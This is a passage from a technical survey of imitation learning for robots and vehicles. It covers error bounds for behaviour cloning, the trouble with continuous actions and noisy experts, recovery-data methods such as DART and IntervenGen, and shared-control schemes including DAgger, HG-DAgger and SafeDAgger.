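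The horizon $H$ does not appear in this formula. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner loses at most 8.5 per cent of $R$, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. The absolute loss can still grow linearly with $H$, as in the best bounds for interactive learning. If the car can earn a reward of up to 1 at every step, then $R = H$, and the maximum loss rises from 8.5 over 100 steps to 850 over 10,000.

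The proof counts runs instead of steps. Let $q$ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a run. This probability is the same whichever of them is driving, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. The learner can therefore lose at most $Rq$, and the expert's recordings are enough to estimate $q$. The proof doesn't need to convert an error rate on the expert's situations into one on the learner's, which was the step that caused trouble in the older proof.

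The lane example shows why a longer run need not hurt. Although an error has more time to do damage, it is also more likely to show up in the recordings. A policy with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step would disagree with the expert at least once in 63 per cent of 100-step recordings. Its chance of matching ten recordings perfectly is about 1 in 23,000. If the expert's policy is among the candidates, at least one of them matches all ten, so training can reject the faulty policy.

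The size of $\Pi$ also has to stay under control as the horizon grows. Foster and colleagues expect this when one network makes the decisions at every step, which they say is true of virtually all practical work. If each step has a separate policy to learn, the old gap returns. With a reward of up to 1 per step and a deterministic expert, the bounds grow as follows:

| Method | One network for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
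|---|---|---|
| Cloning with logarithmic loss | $H$ | $H^2$ |
| Interactive learning (DAgger) | $\mu H$ | $\mu H$ |

Foster and colleagues also prove that in a task with two situations, two actions and $\mu = 1$, any learner, interactive or not, loses at least a constant times $H/n$. So for some sets of policies, interaction can't improve on cloning, even when mistakes are easy to undo. An expert that acts partly at random makes learning harder for both cloning and interactive methods. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations then has to grow with $H^2$, even with interaction.

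#### Tests on a walking figure and a video game

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d and BeamRider. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right. BeamRider is an Atari game in which the player shoots enemies, and the policy takes the screen image as input. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and each learner was a network of the same design that started from new random weights. The researchers scaled rewards so that the expert averaged about 1 at every horizon.

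In Walker2d the learner's shortfall stayed about the same as the horizon grew. In BeamRider it shrank slightly, possibly because longer recordings contain more examples. But a car avoiding obstacles on a grid did slightly worse over longer runs, and a language model that had to close brackets in the right order did clearly worse. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the task gets longer, and a rough measure of the networks' complexity rose as they expected.

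These results support the theorem in a setting where the experimenters had ensured that its assumptions held. The learner had the same design as its expert, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly. This is not guaranteed when the expert is human. Bagnell describes a small aircraft that learned to fly between trees by imitating a human pilot. It sometimes dodged a tree, lost sight of it and then hit it sideways while avoiding another. The policy reacted only to what was in view, so it could not have copied a pilot who remembered the first tree.

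When the expert's policy lies outside the learner's set, the horizon $H$ can matter again. If the best available policy still errs at a rate $\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$ per step, training that only counts mistakes can lose an amount proportional to $RH\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$, which is quadratic in $H$ when $R = H$. Foster and colleagues avoid the extra factor by using the logarithmic loss and a stricter measure of misfit that compares whole runs, but a policy with a small error per step can still fit badly on that measure. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) reports recent work that finds an information bottleneck for offline learning with an imperfect set of policies even when the task has only one step. Some of the advantage of interaction may therefore be unrelated to long horizons.

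Correcting a mistake can be easier than avoiding it. Foster and colleagues show this with a two-step task, which they call somewhat contrived, where an interactive learner's whole advantage comes from learning to recover. The expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern that is hard to learn, while the right second action is easy to learn. An offline learner has to imitate the first action well, which can take an enormous number of demonstrations. An interactive learner needs only a handful of runs, because it can get the first action wrong and learn to fix the result at the second step.

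### Steering angles and other continuous actions

Robots mostly choose continuous actions, such as an angle or a force. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that cloning can fail badly with such actions, even in systems that look safe.

Their safe systems are exponentially stable, which means that the effect of a disturbance fades by a constant factor at each step. Take two runs with states $x$ and $x'$ and control inputs $u$ and $u'$. Stability requires constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$ such that

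$$\lVert x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\rVert \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1 - x'_1\rVert + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\lVert u_k - u'_k\rVert.$$

The effect of any push on a pendulum hanging in thick oil soon dies out. Simchowitz and colleagues require the system to behave this way both when nobody controls it and when the expert does. One might expect a learner's small errors to die out too.

They need not. For policies that are smooth and deterministic, or smooth apart from random noise that is the same in every state, there are stable systems in which

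$$\text{error in the rollout} \;\ge\; C_2\,\min\!\left\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\ \text{a ceiling}\right\}.$$

Here $\epsilon_n$ describes how small the error on the expert's data can get with $n$ demonstrations, $C_2$ is a constant, and the ceiling depends on how steep and how sharply curved the policy may be. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200. The result covers every way of choosing such a policy from the recordings, including offline reinforcement learning, which also uses recorded rewards.

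#### Two systems that look the same

The proof relies on two systems, A and B, that cannot be told apart from the expert's recordings. Each has a state made of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the recordings that matter, $x_1$ is always zero, so the learner has examples of the expert's response to $x_2$ but none of its response to $x_1$. The response to $x_2$ is the same in both systems, but in system A, copying it cancels the link between $x_2$ and $x_1$ that would otherwise have kept $x_1$ under control.

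A small error elsewhere in the task then pushes $x_1$ away from zero. Let $a$ be the strength of the learner's response to $x_1$. With one choice of the numbers in the construction, each step multiplies the deviation by

$$1.5 + a \ \text{ in system A}, \qquad -0.875 + a \ \text{ in system B}.$$

The deviation shrinks in system A only if $a$ lies between −2.5 and −0.5, and in system B only if $a$ lies between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value works for both. The best compromise, −0.3125, makes the deviation grow by about 19 per cent a step in either system, or about 31-fold in 20 steps. The expert knows which system it is in, so it uses −1.5 in A and 0.875 in B. But it never needs to make that correction in the recordings, so they contain no examples for the learner to copy.

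Simchowitz and colleagues built such a system in simulation and trained policies on it. During training, the loss on held-out demonstrations fell while performance in rollouts got worse. Random control signals did better than all the learned policies, because the system settles down unless something disturbs it systematically. Diffusion policies, which generate actions from random noise and can represent complicated distributions, did better than plain cloning, and action chunking improved them further.

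Those improvements are possible because the theorem covers only simple policies. In the example above, a policy that alternates between responses of −1.5 and 0.875 removes the deviation within two steps in either system. A policy with memory could identify the system from how its first response changes $x_1$ and respond correctly from then on.

Imitation is harder in unstable systems, where disturbances grow when nobody corrects them, as with a pole balanced on its end. In some of these tasks, the error grows like $2^H$ over $H$ steps, up to a ceiling, so 10 steps multiply it by about 1,000 and 20 steps by about a million. This holds for any offline method and any policy, including random policies and policies with memory, provided that the state has enough dimensions. The expert in these tasks keeps the system perfectly stable, so its recordings don't show how errors can grow.

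The same paper proves a positive result for expert data that are well spread out, meaning roughly that the expert's states cover a region smoothly instead of lying along a thin line. If the expert also stabilises the system, both policies are smooth, and the training error is small enough, the rollout error of ordinary cloning grows only in proportion to $H$. This holds even if the system is unstable without the expert. Data spread around the ideal path also show how to return to it. A skilled and consistent operator doesn't produce such recordings, but adding noise while the expert acts is one way to get them.

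### Why the two results are compatible

Foster and colleagues count a disagreement whenever the learner's action differs from the expert's. This works when the actions are left, straight and right, but it doesn't work for a steering angle, because a learned network will almost never match an angle exactly. A learner that steers 12.31 degrees when the expert steered 12.30 counts as disagreeing. The probability $q$ of at least one disagreement is then 1, and the bound reduces to the already known fact that the learner loses at most $R$.

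Simchowitz and colleagues make this precise with a simple learning problem. Suppose the expert's action is an unknown function of a number between 0 and 1, whose slope never exceeds 1 in either direction. From $n$ exact examples, a learner can reduce its typical error to about $1/n$. But if any difference counts as disagreement, its expected rate of disagreement is still 1 however large $n$ is. The Ross and Bagnell bound has the same limitation because it also starts from the probability of choosing a different action.

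The two theorems describe different tasks. Long runs need not be a special problem for cloning when the learner can match the expert's choices exactly. When it can only come close, the outcome depends on whether small deviations grow, and stability under the expert's control is not enough to keep them small. Neither theorem is enough to predict what a particular robot will do. Walker2d has continuous actions, for example, but its learner's shortfall did not grow with the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues show that growing deviations can cause failures in systems that look harmless, but not how common such failures are.

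An engineer might try to get back to the easier case by rounding each angle to one of a fixed set of values. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can itself grow exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies this approach and finds an error of order

$$H \times (\text{statistical error} + \text{rounding error}),$$

with lower bounds showing that offline cloning cannot generally improve on this rate. Linear growth would be good news, but it can't hold in the unstable systems where every offline method fails. Rounding helps only where the system itself keeps small deviations small. Lazzati and colleagues likewise prove that error can grow like $2^H$ for policies that use only the current state, and that chunking slows this growth without removing it.

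### Experts who make mistakes

The theorems so far assume that the recordings show what the expert meant to do. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, drop that assumption. In their model, each action comes from a good expert with probability $1-\eta$ and from noise with probability $\eta$. The learner sees the noisy actions but has to perform as well as the good expert would without the noise.

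Offline learning becomes extremely expensive. Once $\eta$ is larger than about $1/H$, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case grows in proportion to

$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}.$$

With noise in 5 per cent of actions, this factor is about 190 for a 100-step task and about 32,000 for a 200-step task. Only 0.6 per cent of 100-step recordings would contain no noise at all. If a learner can instead query the same noisy expert about the situations it reaches itself, the number of rounds it needs grows at most with $H^2$. Doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps then multiplies that number by four instead of about 170.

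These main results assume that the learner knows the amount and form of the noise, which would rarely be true with a human operator. Sriraman and colleagues extend part of the analysis to unknown noise when the good expert is deterministic. In their tests of language models on two arithmetic tasks, interactive training did about as well as cloning when the teacher was reliable and much better when the teacher was noisy. Random noise is a crude model of human error, since a tired operator tends to repeat the same slip. But it covers a case that Foster and colleagues' theorem leaves out, in which cloning falls behind because the recordings contain mistakes, even though the learner could represent the good expert perfectly.

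## Remedies that do not put the learner in control

A learner needs examples of how to recover from errors, but it doesn't have to make those errors itself. Engineers can produce the examples by altering recorded demonstrations, disturbing the expert or setting up failures by hand. If these methods work well enough, nobody has to supervise a partly trained robot and take control from it.

A remedy that does not put the learner in control would avoid a lot of work and risk. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists three drawbacks of DAgger: correcting the learner is tedious for people, a poorly trained robot can get into dangerous situations, and retraining it after every round takes a lot of computing. *IntervenGen* (Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2024) adds that a person who steps in when needed has to watch the robot constantly, and may have to make many corrections to cover the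 range of its mistakes.

### Computing the right action near the recordings

The oldest remedy is the one Pomerleau built into ALVINN. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, which showed the road as if the van had been in a different position. It chose random shifts of up to 1.25 metres and random rotations of up to 6 degrees, in either direction. Pomerleau knew the camera's position and angle relative to the ground, so the software could produce the new views using perspective geometry alone.

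Each altered image also needed a steering direction. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was heading for a point a fixed distance ahead, and that the correct direction from the altered position led to the same point. Suppose the point is 20 metres ahead and the altered image places the van 1 metre too far to the right. The point now lies about 3 degrees to the left, so the new label is a gentle left turn.

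Training used a pool of 200 images. Each new camera image and its 14 altered copies replaced 15 old images with similar steering directions, so a long straight stretch couldn't remove all the images of bends from the pool. The network could drive after about 50 rounds, so it learned from roughly 50 real images and 700 altered ones. The paper has no comparison with a network trained only on unaltered images, so it doesn't show how much the alterations contributed.

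This method requires an engineer to know how both the view and the right action change when the vehicle moves. That is simple for a van on a road and much harder for a gripper that is touching something. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CCIL*, therefore learn the missing knowledge from the demonstrations. They train a model $\hat f(s,a)$ to predict how the state changes when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. For each recorded state $s^{*}$ and action $a^{*}$, they then look for a new state $s^{G}$ from which the same action would lead to $s^{*}$:

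$$s^{G} + \hat f(s^{G}, a^{*}) = s^{*}$$

Suppose the expert's gripper moves 1 centimetre to the right, reaches a point P and then moves 1 centimetre down. The recorded action at P is "down", so the method calculates that a gripper 1 centimetre above P could reach P by moving down. The expert was never above P, but the training data now pair that position with "down". A variant of the method changes the action slightly before solving for the starting state.

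The computed action is only as good as the model, and the model has seen nothing but the expert's path. Ke and colleagues limit the damage by assuming local continuity, which means that a small change in state or action makes only a small difference to what happens next. Let $f$ be the real change in state, $\varepsilon$ the model's error on the recorded step, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ limits on how steeply $f$ and $\hat f$ vary nearby. Then

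$$\lVert f(s^{G},a^{*}) - \hat f(s^{G},a^{*})\rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon + (K_1+K_2)\,\lVert s^{G}-s^{*}\rVert.$$

The possible error grows with distance from the recording, so the method discards new states that are too far away. In a simulated pendulum, where the true motion is known, the average error was 0.024, below the formula's limit of 0.065.

Ke and colleagues tested five methods on 14 simulated tasks, and their own did best on 10. In a walking task with noisy sensors and motors, their method raised the average score of behaviour cloning from 1,923 to 3,538. In a button-pressing task the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and in another walking task a simpler method that trains on noisy data did better.

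*Data Efficient Behavior Cloning for Fine Manipulation via Continuity-based Corrective Labels* (Deshpande, Ke and colleagues, 2024) then tested the method on a real robot that holds a pair of chopsticks. The success rate rose from 23 to 83 per cent for picking up a 1-centimetre cube, from 58 to 72 per cent for inserting a Lego gear, and from 17 to 48 per cent for lifting a coin off a table. The method helped most when there were few demonstrations. The robot relied on a motion-capture system to locate objects, so these results don't show that the method works from camera images. Ke and colleagues leave that as an open problem.

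Computed labels use only the expert's recordings, so the exponential lower bounds from the previous section still apply. The worst unstable systems therefore require collecting different data.

### Disturbing the expert

In noise injection, the expert stays in control while a computer adds small random disturbances to the expert's commands on their way to the robot. The robot drifts, the expert steers it back, and the computer records what the expert did.

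The disturbances should resemble the learner's mistakes, but nobody knows those mistakes until the learner has trained. DART gets round this by estimating them in stages. It trains a first policy on a few demonstrations, then measures how the policy's actions differ from the expert's on recordings held back from training:

$$\hat\Sigma = \text{average of } \big(\pi_\theta(s)-\pi_E(s)\big)\big(\pi_\theta(s)-\pi_E(s)\big)^{\top}$$

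The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ describes the size and direction of the typical error. If the policy steers badly but handles the throttle well, the noise will mostly disturb the steering. The learner will probably make larger errors in its own rollouts than on the expert's recordings, so DART then scales the noise up and uses it to collect more demonstrations.

Laskey and colleagues compared DART with DAgger on four simulated walking and running figures, using a trained network as the expert. DART matched DAgger on all four, and on Humanoid, the most complex figure, it needed a third of the computing time. DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5 per cent during recording, whereas the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80 per cent less than the expert. On a real machine, such low reward can mean a fall.

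They also tested DART with four people who had worked with robots. Each person operated a real robot that had to push household objects aside to reach a mustard bottle, recording 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. Policies trained with DART succeeded 79 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for those trained by ordinary cloning. When the researchers doubled the variance of the noise, the success rate fell to 72 per cent, perhaps because the operators could not cope with the disturbances. They did not compare DART with DAgger on the real robot.

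The theory behind DART is weaker than these results. Laskey and colleagues bound the covariate shift by a measure of how much the learner's runs differ from the recorded ones. Without noise, this measure can be infinite because the learner takes actions the expert never would. Adding noise makes it finite, but the bound can still be too large to be useful.

### Guarantees without interaction

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) give much stronger guarantees in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They compare two errors. $E_{\text{demo}}$ is the sum of squared differences between the learner's actions and the expert's over a recorded run. $E_{\text{run}}$ is the sum of how far the learner's own run departs from the expert's at each step, capped at 1 per step, when both start in the same place.

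Their first theorem covers systems that are exponentially stable even when nobody controls them. Let $\rho < 1$ be the factor by which a disturbance shrinks at each step. If the robot carries out action chunks of sufficient length $\ell$, then

$$E_{\text{run}} \;\le\; C_1\,E_{\text{demo}} \qquad\text{when}\qquad \ell > \frac{\log K}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

Neither $C_1$ nor $K$ depends on the horizon. Both depend on how stable the system is and how sharply the policy can react.

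Chunking helps because a learner's reaction to a small deviation may be wrong. Suppose a wrong reaction can triple a deviation, and deviations shrink by 10 per cent per step while the robot follows a fixed sequence. A policy that reacts at every step could make a deviation grow 2.7-fold each time. If it reacts only once every 11 steps, the deviation shrinks to about 94 per cent of its previous size over each 11-step cycle.

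The theorem also assumes that each chunk comes from a policy that would be stable in some model of the system, though not necessarily an accurate one. The robot must also carry out a long chunk without taking new observations, not just predict one. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. Success rose sharply when the robot carried out slightly longer chunks, and depended much less on how many steps the network predicted.

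Robot arms often meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure, has no such controller, and chunking ruined its performance.

Their second theorem is for systems that are stable only while the expert is in control. Here the engineer records half the demonstrations normally and half with random noise of size $\sigma$ added to the commands. If the system and the policies are smooth, and $\sigma$ is below a limit that depends on how smooth they are, then

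$$E_{\text{run}} \;\le\; C_2\,\frac{H}{\sigma^{2}}\,E_{\text{mix}},$$

where $E_{\text{mix}}$ is the learner's error on the mixed recordings. For a given $E_{\text{mix}}$, doubling the length of the task doubles the bound, where the earlier lower bounds had exponential growth.

The noise doesn't have to resemble the learner's mistakes. Both enter the system through the same controls, so the noise most enlarges the deviations that would grow fastest after a mistake. The recordings therefore contain more examples of the deviations that the learner most needs to see.

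The computer has to record the action the expert intended, because training on the disturbed action was catastrophic in the HalfCheetah tests. Some recordings also have to be free of noise, since noise shifts the average path away from the one the expert would normally follow.

On HalfCheetah, plain noise did about as well as DAgger and DART when it was large enough, even though the engineer collected all the data at once and never ran the learner. On Humanoid, plain noise reliably improved performance, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse results to the poor rollouts of DAgger's early policies and the way DART shapes its noise. They conclude that near-optimal imitation in this setting does not require repeated interaction with the expert.

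In earlier tests by Laskey and colleagues, by contrast, plain noise did badly and produced unsafe policies. The amount of noise may explain the difference. Laskey and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every control, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat disturbances of about 0.4 per control as already sizeable on HalfCheetah, where each control runs from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues also mixed in clean recordings. Plain noise can evidently work, but someone has to choose the right amount.

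This is the best case for doing without override, but it depends on an ideal expert. The expert in these simulations was a trained network that responded to every disturbance immediately and in the same way, whereas a human operator reacts late and gets tired. Zhang and colleagues also warn that random noise may be undesirable on highly dexterous robots, and they leave open how much interaction would add.

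### Small deviations and dropped objects

All the remedies so far deal with small deviations from the expert's path, such as a van 1 metre off centre or a gripper a few millimetres too high. Dropping a cup is different because little changes as the grip weakens, but local continuity fails when the cup slips and the whole situation changes. Ke and colleagues discard regions where continuity fails when they compute labels, and Zhang and colleagues assume in their noise theorem that there are no such regions.

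Noise occasionally makes an expert drop something, and the recording then includes a real recovery. But noise mild enough for the expert to keep working rarely does this. Chunking adds no examples of recovery, and it slows the robot's response to a slip.

These methods can still reduce the number of dropped objects. Grasping a coin with chopsticks fails if the tips are slightly out of place, so a policy that corrects its position early will fail less often. However, the methods do not make the policy any better prepared to respond if the coin falls anyway.

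### Failures made on purpose

An engineer can teach a robot to recover from a failure by recording demonstrations that start in the failed state. Ge and colleagues had people set up failed states, such as a brush that had missed its tube or a disk lying crooked against its groove, and record how to correct them. Some recordings used teleoperation, but in most, a person wearing a head-mounted camera fixed the problem with their own hands.

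People produced 516.5 valid recovery recordings per operator hour by hand, compared with 49.0 by teleoperation, including time for set-up, resets and discarded attempts. They recorded ordinary successes by hand almost as quickly, at 504.3 per hour, so the tenfold gain came from leaving out the robot and had little to do with recovery.

However, a hand doesn't move like a gripper, so Ge and colleagues don't train the robot to copy it. They use the human recordings to teach a network to recognise when a correction is needed and how much corrective movement remains. They use the robot's own recordings to teach the direction of the movement and the motor commands. The table gives average success rates over four tasks, with 80 runs for each figure.

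| Training data per task | Success from a normal start | Success from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes, 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| The same robot data, 300 human successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| The same robot data, 300 human recoveries, simply mixed | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same robot data, 300 human recoveries, Ge and colleagues' method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

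Fifty robot recoveries take about an hour to record, and they raised the success rate after a failure from zero to over half without anyone overriding a policy. Human recoveries were almost useless on their own but valuable when combined with robot recoveries. When Ge and colleagues spent the same operator time recording only robot recoveries, they collected 80, and the success rate after a failure reached only 60 per cent.

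Simulation is another source of failures. Hoque and colleagues use it to multiply a small number of human takeovers, so their method, IntervenGen, reduces the need for override without removing it. They studied robots with a wrong estimate of where an object is:

1. A policy trained on clean demonstrations acts on the wrong estimate, and a person takes over and completes the task. This happens 10 times.
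2. The computer moves the object, gives the policy a new wrong estimate and runs it until it touches something in the wrong place.
3. The computer picks one of the human recoveries, shifts and rotates it to fit the object's true position, and replays it.
4. If the task succeeds, the computer keeps the recovery and discards the mistake that came before it.

Repeating the last three steps produced 1,000 corrections. Hoque and colleagues tested the resulting policies 50 times on each task.

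| Data added to the original policy's training set | Nut insertion | Two-piece assembly | Coffee pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| 10 human takeovers | 40% | 6% | 10% |
| 1,000 generated clean demonstrations | 64% | 16% | 18% |
| 1,000 generated corrections, no new mistakes | 86% | 52% | 42% |
| 1,000 generated corrections, new mistakes | 98% | 70% | 80% |

In the assembly task, ten human takeovers took 3.6 minutes and 100 took 29.9 minutes. The 100 takeovers gave a success rate of 46 per cent, well below the 70 per cent from generated corrections. But 100 generated corrections gave only 24 per cent, so they were less effective than the same number of human ones.

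The method needs rigid objects, slow movements and exact knowledge of where everything is while it generates data. In the main tests, the policy also received the object's true position on contact, which a real robot would have to infer from touch. When the policy received only a rough clue, success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points.

Other systems do without human takeovers. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator to produce failures together with movements that fix them. A model trained on this data improved three existing vision-language-action models by up to 22.6 per cent on average across several simulated tasks. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) describes a system that disturbs a robot's actions inside a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen next. Because the system generates the disturbance,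 it can compute the correction. One reason to work this way is that causing real failures on purpose can damage the robot.

### Are these the learner's own mistakes?

Hu and colleagues object to staged failures because the learner may go wrong in a way the engineer didn't choose. The same objection applies to shifts and noise.

The most direct evidence is in the two bottom rows of the IntervenGen table, where running the policy to produce new mistakes raised success by 12 to 38 percentage points compared with reusing the 10 original ones. In a block-grasping task on a real robot, it raised success from 60 to 90 per cent, though with only 10 trials each. These results show that a wide range of mistakes is valuable, but not that the mistakes have to be the learner's, because the original 10 were the learner's too. A fair test of that would compare 1,000 of the learner's mistakes with 1,000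 random ones.

The noise experiments come closer to testing whether a learner must train on its own mistakes to recover from small deviations. If it had to, plain noise should have performed clearly worse than DAgger on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, but it didn't.

The evidence on larger failures is thinner. Ge and colleagues drew their test failures from the same families as their training failures, so the 85 per cent applies to problems that somebody had foreseen. Their runs from a normal start are more informative, because the policy itself caused any failure there. With the same robot data and simple mixing, a policy trained on 300 human recoveries succeeded in 57 of 80 runs (71.2 per cent), and one trained on 300 human successes succeeded in 51 (63.8 per cent). That difference could easily be chance. The full method reached 64 successes, but it also changed the network.

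A better measure is how often a policy recovers from failures that it caused itself. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports this for four models on a small robot arm. The best, π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, recovered in 30.8 per cent of cases, and the worst in 3.2 per cent. The samples were small. One model, ACT, recovered in 2 of 31 cases, and it got stuck repeating itself in most of its colour-sorting runs. Measuring recovery in the same way for policies trained with staged failures, random noise and real takeovers would do much to settle the objection.

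ALVINN's swerving on the road with the ditch shows how an engineer can miss a mistake. The shifted and rotated images all had the ditch on the right. Mirror images might have prevented the swerving, but Pomerleau discovered it only by letting the network drive in the opposite direction.

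## Shared control: how a learner and a human divide the controls

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, makes a routine of letting the learner act so that its mistakes come to light. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011 as the following procedure:

1. The expert performs the task, and the computer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task, and the computer stores every situation it reaches.
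3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The computer adds the answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

In the racing game described earlier, each round was one lap, and after 15 rounds the policy never fell off the track. Ross and colleagues also tried Super Mario Bros., a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so a cloned policy that ended up pressed against one often stayed there. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but the expert then supplied the action that would free them.

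### Why DAgger is awkward with people

A planning program can easily answer thousands of such questions, but people find it much harder, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues explain in *HG-DAgger* (2018). The driver holds a steering wheel whose movements the computer records but which does not steer the car. Drivers normally turn the wheel a little, see how the car responds and adjust. If the learner drifts to the right, the driver turns left and nothing happens, so the driver may turn further left. The computer then stores an exaggerated angle as the correct answer. Zhang and Cho make the same objection in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016).

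The person at the wheel also can't stop the learner from doing something dangerous. Ross and colleagues partly address this by having the machine carry out the expert's action with probability $\beta$ at each step, and the learner's action otherwise. The value of $\beta$ starts at 1 and falls from round to round. In the Mario game, halving $\beta$ each round gave a slightly longer average distance than removing the expert after the first round (3,030 versus 2,980), possibly because the expert's occasional moves freed the character when it got stuck.

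Deciding who has control by a coin toss at each step works when the expert is a program, but it causes problems for a human driver. Kelly and colleagues ran DAgger on a driving task with $\beta$, the driver's chance of having control at each step, set to 0.85 in the first round and multiplied by 0.85 after each round. The driver had about a 20 per cent chance of keeping control for ten steps in a row in the first round, and about 3 in 10,000 in the fifth. The driver feels the switches as a delay in the steering, and people adapt to such delays, sometimes by overcorrecting. Switching between two controllers can also make a vehicle unstable even if each could keep it steady alone. A high $\beta$ would reduce the problem, but the learner would then rarely reach situations caused by its own actions, and at $\beta = 1$ DAgger is the same as ordinary cloning.

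### Four ways to share the controls

Shared control is an arrangement in which a human and a machine both have authority over the same controls. Its gating rule decides who has them at each moment. Let $a_t^{H}$ be the human's command at step $t$, $a_t^{R}$ the learner's command, and $g_t$ the human's share of control, between 0 and 1. The machine carries out the action

$$a_t = g_t\,a_t^{H} + (1-g_t)\,a_t^{R}.$$

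Gating rules differ in what sets the human's share:

| Gating rule | Human's share $g_t$ | What sets it | Real override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixing | 0 or 1 | A coin toss at each step | No |
| Blending | Anything from 0 to 1 | Usually software | Only if the human can raise the share to 1 |
| Human gating | 0 or 1 | The human | Yes |
| Machine gating | 0 or 1 | Software | Not without a separate switch |

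An override is real only if the human can choose when to take control. Under machine gating, the human has full control after the software hands it over, but until then the human's commands have no effect. This limitation matters most when the software fails to detect a problem.

Blending gives the human influence at every step, but not always enough to overrule the learner. Suppose the learner has a 60 per cent share of the control and pushes an arm to the left while the human pushes it equally hard to the right. The arm still moves left, at a fifth of the commanded speed.

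Kelly and colleagues describe an earlier method, Confidence-Based Autonomy, that combines two rules for switching control. The learner asks for help when its confidence is low, and the human can step in at any other time. The researchers worry that the learner's requests would bring back the frequent switching that makes DAgger hard to use.

### HG-DAgger

HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) is designed to give the human long, uninterrupted stretches of control. Kelly and colleagues applied it to a car that had to weave between parked cars, spaced about 30 metres apart, on a two-lane road. They first trained a policy by behaviour cloning on 10,000 of the expert's actions.

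The learner then drives while the expert watches. When the expert judges that the car is in an unsafe situation, the expert takes control, steers back to a safe and stable position, and returns control to the learner. On the real test car, the expert took over by turning the steering wheel and handed back control by pressing a button. In the formula above, $g_t$ is 1 from when the expert turns the wheel until they press the button, and 0 otherwise. The parked cars existed only in simulation, and a separate safety driver monitored the real vehicle throughout.

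The computer adds to the training data only the steps that the expert controls:

$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(o_t, a_t^{H}) : g_t = 1\},$$

where $o_t$ is the learner's observation and $i$ is the number of the round. It leaves out the learner's own driving, good or bad. After each round, it trains a new policy on the original demonstrations and all the takeovers so far. There were five rounds of about 2,000 expert actions each. The last round produced fewer, because by then the learner could stay out of trouble without help.

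HG-DAgger also measures the learner's doubt. The policy is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each propose a steering angle and a speed. In familiar situations the networks should roughly agree, and in unfamiliar ones their answers should spread out. The computer calculates the variance of each output across the networks and combines the variances into one number:

$$d(o_t) = \sqrt{v_{\text{steering}}^2 + v_{\text{speed}}^2}.$$

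If the two variances are 0.3 and 0.4, the doubt is 0.5.

Choosing a doubt value that separates safe from unsafe situations is difficult, so Kelly and colleagues estimate it from the expert's behaviour. Each time the expert takes over, the computer logs the doubt value. After training, the threshold $\tau$ is the average of the last quarter of the log, or the last ten values if there were 40 takeovers. The average leaves out the earlier takeovers because they interrupted policies that had much less training than the final one.

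Engineers use the threshold $\tau$ to judge where the finished policy is likely to be reliable. It plays no part in the gating, since the human decides who drives during training and the policy drives alone afterwards. In simulation, the policy's collision rate was about 12 times higher when it started from positions with doubt above $\tau$. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a later system could use the threshold to switch to a more cautious controller.

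Kelly and colleagues say the method does not suit tasks where a person can't quickly recognise and react to an unsafe situation. The person also has to decide when to hand back control, which means guessing how the robot will behave next, as Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues point out in *LazyDAgger* (2021).

### Letting software ask for help

SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho introduced in 2016, uses a second neural network, the safety policy, to decide whether the learner or the expert drives. The safety policy predicts, without asking the expert, whether the learner's steering would differ too much from the expert's. A situation counts as unsafe if the squared difference is above 0.0025, which means a gap of more than 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. About 22 per cent of the initial training images were unsafe by this standard.

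In SafeDAgger, the expert drives when the safety policy predicts an unsafe situation, and only those situations go into the training data. Zhang and Cho compared this with DAgger in a car-racing simulator, adding 30,000 examples for each method in each of the first two rounds and 10,000 in the third. DAgger's examples were a random sample of everything the car had encountered. SafeDAgger learned faster, and after three rounds its policy drove perfectly on the test tracks. The safety policy also helped a policy trained only by ordinary cloning, which drove perfectly with the expert taking over 7 per cent of the time on empty roads and 11 per cent in traffic.

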